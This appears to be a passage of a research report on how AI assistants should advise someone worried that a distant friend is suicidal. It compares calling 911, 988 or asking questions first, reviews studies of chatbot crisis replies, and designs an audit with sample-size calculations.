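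Many of these countries rarely prosecute, so an assistant should tell a bystander that a call could lead to an arrest, not that it will, and suggest medical help first. If the friend has hurt himself, he should get treatment despite the risk of a criminal case. The bystander should call an ambulance where one is likely to come, or get him to a hospital by car, and tell the doctors the truth about what happened, since his treatment may depend on it. If he is only thinking about suicide, a trusted relative, a doctor or a local helpline can help without reporting anything to the police, though the bystander should ask a helpline about its policy first. The bystander should call the police only if the friend may be dying and nobody else can reach him.

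### Which parts of the advice travel

Advice such as trying to reach the friend again and asking him directly about suicide works almost anywhere, but whom to call depends on where he is.

| US advice | England | Canada | France | Where attempts are a crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 911 if he is hurt | 999, ask for an ambulance | 911 | 15 | Ambulance or hospital; police may become involved |
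| Call 988 about a friend | 111, mental health option | 988, a separate service | 3114 | A local helpline, if there is one |
| Ask police for a welfare check | Police may decline | Police may go, usually armed | Call 15 first | Could start a criminal case |
| Ask for a crisis team | Ask 111 what is available | 211 in Toronto; varies elsewhere | The doctor at 15 decides | Often no such team |

The same number can reach different services in different countries, so an assistant can't build this table by swapping one number for another. In the United Kingdom, 999 is the right number for someone who is bleeding, and 111 is for people who need health advice but not an ambulance. In New Zealand, 111 is the emergency number for police, fire and ambulance. The sample answer in Saltz and Leibowicz gives 111 as the UK number for a user in immediate danger, although it also lists local emergency services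 as an option.

### Whether assistants give the right number

The main published test of this covered 29 chatbots, 24 made for mental health and five general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Scienceline. The researchers posed as a suicidal user and checked, among other things, whether each chatbot gave the correct emergency number. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most gave American numbers unless the researchers supplied a location. Even with a location, only slightly more than half gave the right one.

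That result is mainly about small mental health apps, and it predates the current assistants. ChatGPT and Claude now draw on a directory of helplines in many countries for their banners, so they probably do better for a user at risk. The test doesn't cover a bystander whose friend lives abroad.

Newer scoring schemes do reward local knowledge. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test of mental health answers, gives its highest crisis scores to replies that include accurate local crisis lines and explain how to reach them. Unlike most of the audits described earlier, it also lowers the score of replies that assume a crisis where there is none. But a reply could earn full marks for listing a correct helpline in England and still tell the bystander to request a police check that the local force will refuse.

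Before giving any number, an assistant needs to know what country the friend is in now. His nationality, his phone's area code and the user's location are poor substitutes. It then needs his city or county, because the Toronto service and the policies of English police forces are local. It also needs to know whether the user is in the same country as the friend. Someone in London who dials 999 about a friend in Ohio reaches a British operator, so they need the full number, including the US country code, of the 911 center or police department that serves the friend's address.

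## What an assistant should say: three positions and a test

An assistant can respond to the bystander's question in three ways. It can send the bystander straight to 911 (911 first). It can start with 988 or a crisis team and keep 911 for injuries and danger to others (988 first). Or it can ask a few questions, explain who is likely to come, and let the bystander choose (questions first).

### Who holds each position

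Nobody seems to argue that an assistant should recommend 911 whenever a life may be at risk. OpenAI comes closest in its advice to Trusted Contacts, which treats a suicide plan as enough reason to call emergency services. The best argument for recommending 911 first is that a frightened person will follow one clear instruction but may be confused by several. A bystander is also poorly equipped to judge the danger, whereas a dispatcher has a script and can send someone.

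Even supporters of 988 give this instruction in extreme cases. If a patient has the means to carry out a suicide plan and intends to do so right away, SAMHSA's *Advising People on Using 988 Versus 911* (2024) tells health providers to contact 911 and stay with the patient until responders arrive.

SAMHSA recommends 988 for nearly everyone else with suicidal thoughts. It reasons that talking to a counselor is often enough, and that people who see 911 as punitive may not ask for help at all. NAMI (2022) also wants mental health professionals, not the criminal justice system, to respond to people in crisis.

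Project Semicolon's *When to Call for Help* turns the 988-first position into a checklist for friends and relatives. They should call 911 if the person is harming themselves, has a weapon and has said they will use it, or needs medical care after self-harm. They should also call 911 if they can't keep the person safe and the person won't go for help voluntarily. If the person expresses suicidal thoughts and the friend doesn't know what to do, the checklist recommends 988. The checklist works less well when nobody answers the phone. The bystander in the example doesn't know what to do, which points to 988, but also can't keep the man safe, which points toward 911.

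*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to defending asking questions first. It recommends that developers test chatbots that ask what makes human contact difficult, explain what a proposed connection would involve, and help the user choose a feasible next step. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view, based on interviews with 16 experts and 53 written accounts by people who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis. It argues that a responsible chatbot should leave the user better prepared to take a positive step, usually toward another person.

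Both teams wrote about users who are in crisis themselves and who bear the consequences if they choose badly. A bystander is choosing for someone else, so respect for the user's choice is a weaker argument for asking a bystander questions first. The stronger argument is that the bystander may know things the assistant doesn't, such as whether a neighbor has a key.

### What people with suicidal thoughts say they want

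In their November 2026 survey, Varadarajan and colleagues questioned 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had wished to be dead or thought about killing themselves in the past year. The researchers asked participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot, "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it," and to rank six possible responses.

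The favorite option was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. The most divisive was to connect the person to a human immediately, which 21.8 percent ranked first and 24.8 percent ranked last.

The researchers also scored each respondent's preference. Three of the six responses relied on crisis resources or a human, and three kept the conversation going. The score is the difference between the average ranks of the two sets. It ranges from −3 to +3 and is positive if the respondent preferred resources or a human. The average score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk.

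The preference for a handoff therefore fell as risk rose, but a score of +0.07 is close to indifference, not opposition. In the score, a crisis line's number and a live connection to a human also count as the same kind of response, though someone who fears the police may see them very differently. Asking a few safety questions and then giving tailored resources counted as continuing the conversation. Someone who wanted that would have lowered the score, so the survey doesn't show that people at higher risk want to be left alone with a chatbot.

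These respondents are the people a bystander might call about. They ranked six options for what a chatbot should do for a user who had confided in it, and none was for a friend to call the police. They had also all used AI for emotional support, so they may like talking to chatbots more than most people do. The friend's wishes should influence whom the bystander calls, but he may need a visit even if he dreads one.

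Other answers in the survey are more useful for wording the advice. Of the respondents, 21.3 percent had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One feared that nobody would look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's, if they went into the hospital. Of seven qualities of a chatbot's reply, respondents rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations highest and emotional warmth lowest, though both scored well. This supports telling people that the police may come, at least if the preferences of those who receive the visit should count.

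Respondents whose chatbots had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions to seek professional or crisis support had no clear association with contacting anyone. These are correlations based on people's memories of a whole year, but they suggest that a worried friend who is already involved is valuable, and that an assistant shouldn't treat that friend only as someone who can call 911.

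People who use chatbots for support don't necessarily trust them in an emergency. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental health problems. The participants found chatbots helpful for everyday worries and loneliness but inadequate for suicidal thoughts.

### Whether detail delays action

No study seems to have timed how quickly bystanders act after reading a short answer compared with a long one. The indirect evidence is mixed. Ajmani and colleagues cite research which found that crisis-line notices beside search results did little to get people to call, so people often ignore even a simple instruction. But those notices were for people who were themselves at risk, and someone frightened for a friend may be much more willing to act.

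Some detail may even speed things up. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety, in which a personal introduction from one provider to the next worked significantly better than an electronic referral. An assistant can tell the bystander what to say in the first ten seconds of the call, though it can't introduce anyone to a dispatcher.

An assistant can also ask questions and give advice in the same reply. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, 73 percent of first replies to suicidal users included both a question about the user's safety and a recommendation to get help. A reply causes a serious delay only if the assistant withholds advice until the user answers. Reading a hundred extra words takes 25 seconds at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, but a round of questions can take several minutes if the bystander has to look for the answers.

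### Whether a warning about police deters needed calls

Many people already fear that asking for help will bring the police, and an assistant can't remove that fear by leaving the police out of its answer. SAMHSA acknowledges that such fears make people hesitate and advises health providers to talk about them. But reassurance can easily go too far, as it does in SAMHSA's own guide. In the detailed scenarios, SAMHSA explains that 988 may involve law enforcement if there is an immediate risk to safety, yet in a summary of key points it tells behavioral health providers to reassure people about 988's "lack of law enforcement involvement." Someone who has heard only the summary and then finds officers at the door has good reason to distrust the next reassurance.

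A warning can still do harm by discouraging needed calls. If an unneeded police visit does a fiftieth of the harm of a missed emergency, as in the earlier illustration, a warning has to prevent more than 50 unneeded visits for every needed call it stops to do more good than harm. Nobody has measured how many unneeded visits warnings prevent or how many needed calls they stop.

The warning's position in the answer probably matters a great deal. A bystander whose friend is bleeding may hesitate to call 911 if the warning comes first. Putting it after an instruction to call 911 for any injury, and including what to tell the dispatcher, should deter fewer necessary calls and make the visit safer.

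### Whether assistants can give accurate local numbers

To recommend 911 to a bystander who is far away, the assistant has to find the number of the emergency call center that serves the friend's location. Recommending 988 requires less local knowledge, unless the friend needs a crisis team that the counselor can't send. Asking questions first requires the most, because the assistant has to know who would come to the friend's address at that hour.

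The evidence on whether assistants can do this is discouraging but mostly old. Scienceline reports that none of the 29 chatbots in the emergency-number study described earlier gave an adequate response. A reporter for The Verge found that Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI all gave American crisis lines, though some of the chatbots asked for a location to look up local support. Asking for a location is the right approach, as long as the assistant asks a bystander where the friend is, not where the bystander is.

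Searching the web helps only if the pages are current. Partnership to End Addiction's *988 vs 911*, for example, reports the 2025 closure of 988's LGBTQ+ service, which has since reopened. A crisis team's listed hours can also be out of date. An assistant should name a local service only after looking it up, give its hours, and fall back on 988 or 911 if the search finds nothing reliable.

### What to do where only police can come

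Suppose a county has no crisis team, someone has to go to the friend's door, and nobody he knows can get there. The bystander will end up asking for the police whichever position the assistant takes, so the positions differ only in how well the assistant prepares the bystander.

NAMI advises relatives to stay calm, tell the officers "this is a mental health crisis," offer information and step out of the way. It also warns that the person may leave in handcuffs in the back of a police car. This advice is for someone at the house. A distant bystander can give the same information to the dispatcher, and can text the person that officers are coming and why, unless the person has threatened anyone or might react to the warning by hurting themselves sooner.

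Asking questions first can go wrong here if the assistant offers a choice that doesn't exist. It should say plainly that only the police can go tonight.

### Three answers to the same message

The answers below respond to the opening example, and the assistant knows nothing else about the friend.

An assistant that puts 911 first might write:

> Call 911 now. Say that your friend lives alone, has texted that he can't go on and isn't answering. Give them his address and read them the text. If he lives in another area, ask the dispatcher to connect you to the center that covers his address.

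With 988 first, the answer might be:

> Call 988 now. You can call about someone else, and a counselor can help you decide what to do or try to reach him. Between calls, keep trying his phone, and ask someone who lives nearby to knock on his door. Call 911 instead if you find out that he has hurt himself, is about to, or is threatening anyone.

An assistant that asks questions first could still begin with the emergency:

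> If he has said he is hurt or about to hurt himself, call 911 now and ask for an ambulance. If you don't know, phone him again and, unless he may have a weapon, ask someone nearby to knock. If nobody can reach him in the next few minutes, call 911 and ask for a check on him. Police will probably come, and they may be armed. Tell the dispatcher that this is a mental health crisis and whether he has a weapon. If he answers and isn't in immediate danger, you can both call 988. What town is he in, and has he attempted suicide before or talked about a plan? I can look up whether a crisis team could go to him tonight.

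Despite its name, this answer puts the questions last, so the bystander can act without replying. It also leaves less for the bystander to decide than a pure version of the position would, because the bystander has a real choice only if the friend turns out to be safe for now.

Which answer works best depends on what is happening in the friend's home.

| The friend's situation | 911 first | 988 first | Questions first |
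|---|---|---|---|
| He has hurt himself | Help sets out soonest | Help may wait for the counselor or a neighbor | Help may wait a few minutes for the checks |
| He is asleep | Police probably wake him | A neighbor may wake him, or the counselor may ask 911 to send someone | A neighbor may wake him; if not, police probably do |
| He is awake and willing to talk | Police probably come anyway | He can talk to a counselor | He can talk to a counselor, and a crisis team may visit |
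| He has a weapon | Officers may not hear about it until the dispatcher asks | A neighbor may walk in unprepared | The neighbor stays away if the bystander suspects a weapon |

Suppose, for illustration, that two of every hundred friends who send such a text and go quiet have hurt themselves. If every bystander follows the 911-first answer, police go to about 98 homes where nobody is injured for every two where someone is. With the questions-first answer, an ambulance may reach the two injured friends a few minutes later, but a phone call or a neighbor's check may make many of the other police visits unnecessary. For some injuries those minutes could be fatal, so the checks have to be quick, and the bystander should do them at the same time where possible.

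The 988-first answer has a serious gap in this example because it omits what to do if the counselor can't reach the friend and no neighbor can go. A good counselor would tell the bystander what to do, but the bystander may spend several minutes explaining the situation first.

The questions-first answer seems best for this message because it keeps the clear instruction about injuries and covers the more common case in which the bystander doesn't know. But at about 130 words, it takes roughly 20 seconds longer to read than the 911-first answer, and a panicking reader might miss the line that applies.

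### Designing the missing audit

An audit of advice to bystanders should vary both urgency and place. The five versions of the evening described earlier would cover the range of urgency: the friend has hurt himself, is about to act and has a weapon, has thoughts of hurting himself but no intent, was talking about his divorce, or doesn't answer. Six places would cover most of the local differences: Columbus, with its 24-hour team; Denver at 11 p.m., when its team has finished; an American county with no team; Toronto; an English city; and Paris. Testing each version in each place gives 30 scenarios.

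Half the messages should name the friend's town. In the rest, a simulated bystander should give the town only if the assistant asks for it, which would show how often assistants recommend local services without knowing where the friend is. The bystander should also say once, as an objection, that they don't want police at the friend's door. What Nepal and colleagues found after users refused help shows why a second exchange is worth testing. The researchers should run the tests in the consumer apps, with web search available.

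#### What to record

Like the other coding schemes described earlier, the one in Stamatis and colleagues can't distinguish advice to call an ambulance from advice to call the police. It has four types of response: advice to seek help from a friend, relative or professional; referral to a hotline; an error message; and "something else."

The missing audit needs a separate yes-or-no code for each of these recommendations:

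- police, including a request for a welfare check
- an ambulance or other medical care
- 911, with no service named
- 988 or another crisis line
- a crisis team without police
- a co-responder team
- a friend, relative or neighbor who could go

Coders should mark every recommendation in an answer, note which comes first, and record whether it depends on a condition, such as "if he is hurt." They should also record whether the assistant asks about injury, weapons and location, and whether it mentions that police may come even if the caller asks only for an ambulance.

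At least two people should independently code a few hundred answers, without knowing which assistant wrote them, before an AI model codes the rest. Nepal and colleagues got 91 percent agreement between their AI coder and a person on the items they kept, but because they used only one person, they couldn't estimate how often two people would agree. Separate yes-or-no codes should also be easier to apply consistently than the single label for type of service that they had to drop.

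Before the test, a panel that includes dispatchers, crisis counselors, clinicians and people who have received a welfare check should decide what a good answer to each scenario would recommend. The researchers can then report two rates for each assistant: how often it recommends 911 first when the panel would, and how often it does so when the panel wouldn't. An assistant that always recommends 911 first would score 100 percent on both, and the second rate would reveal a fault that most existing audits miss. The panel may disagree about the friend who doesn't answer, in which case the researchers should publish the split instead of forcing a single correct answer.

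#### Checking local accuracy

Researchers have to check whether every number and service an assistant names was right on the day of the test. They need to know whether the number works from where the bystander is, and whether the service covers the friend's address and is open at that hour. They also need to know whether the service will take a call about someone else, visit without police, and go if he doesn't answer. They can ask the providers' offices during the day, and they shouldn't place test calls to 911 or 988.

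An assistant could get a perfect score for accuracy by never naming a local service. The audit should therefore also report how often an assistant named a suitable service where one existed.

### How many answers the audit needs

Suppose one assistant recommends the police in 50 percent of its answers and another does so in 60 percent. The audit should have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference (its power), using the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of independent answers needed from each assistant is

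(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.60 − 0.50)² ≈ 384.2,

or 385 after rounding up. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle term measures how much the answers vary, and the last is the square of the difference. A difference half as large needs about four times as many answers, so telling 50 percent from 55 percent would take roughly 1,560 per assistant.

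Thirteen messages for each of the 30 scenarios would give 390 answers per assistant, just above the target. That is enough to compare the assistants' overall rates but not their rates within one level of urgency. Each level would have only 78 answers per assistant, which is enough to tell a rate of 50 percent from one of about 72 percent but could miss a smaller difference.

#### Why repeating a prompt is not enough

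Sending one message 385 times would show only how an assistant responds to that wording, though it would be much easier. If the word "goodbye" in the message happens to make the assistant recommend 911, it will affect nearly every repeat, and the researchers could mistake that effect for the assistant's general behavior.

Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect, the factor by which the sample has to grow because some answers resemble each other. If researchers send each message m times, and the correlation between answers to the same message is r, the design effect is

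1 + (m − 1) × r.

With ten repeats of each message and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same message, the design effect is 5.5. The audit would then need about 2,120 answers per assistant, from 212 different messages, to match the precision of 385 independent answers.

Existing audits use far fewer messages. Nepal and colleagues ran ten conversations from each of 15 opening lines, or 150 per chatbot. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, these carry about as much information as 27 independent conversations, and more repeats of the same lines could not raise that above 30. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes an audit with 30 simulated user profiles, three conversations per profile and nine chatbots. Its 90 conversations per chatbot would be equivalent to about 45 independent ones. The true correlation could differ between models and questions,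 but researchers can estimate it by repeating some of their messages.

Repeating each message shows whether an assistant answers it consistently. An assistant that recommends the police in half of its answers may do so every time for half of the messages, or half of the time for every message. In the second case, two bystanders who type the same words can get different advice by chance.

The 385 figure is also based on giving each assistant different messages. If they all get the same messages, the researchers can compare the answers message by message, which usually requires fewer messages. They should still write each message separately, because 390 copies of one template with only the town changed would be almost as repetitive as one message sent 390 times. A smaller set could instead change only one detail, such as the friend's race, to test whether that alone changes the advice.

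#### Testing what bystanders do

An audit can measure only what assistants write. To find out whether detail delays people or a warning deters them, researchers would have to show the answers to volunteers. They could give each volunteer one version of the evening and a randomly chosen one of the three answers, then record whom the volunteer would call and how long the decision took.

With 385 people per answer, or 1,155 in all, such an experiment could detect the same 10-point difference between any two answers in the share of people who would call 911. It should include the version in which the friend has hurt himself, because deterring a call would do the most harm there. Volunteers who know that nobody is in danger may read more calmly than a real bystander, so the experiment could underestimate how often people miss the important line in a longer answer.
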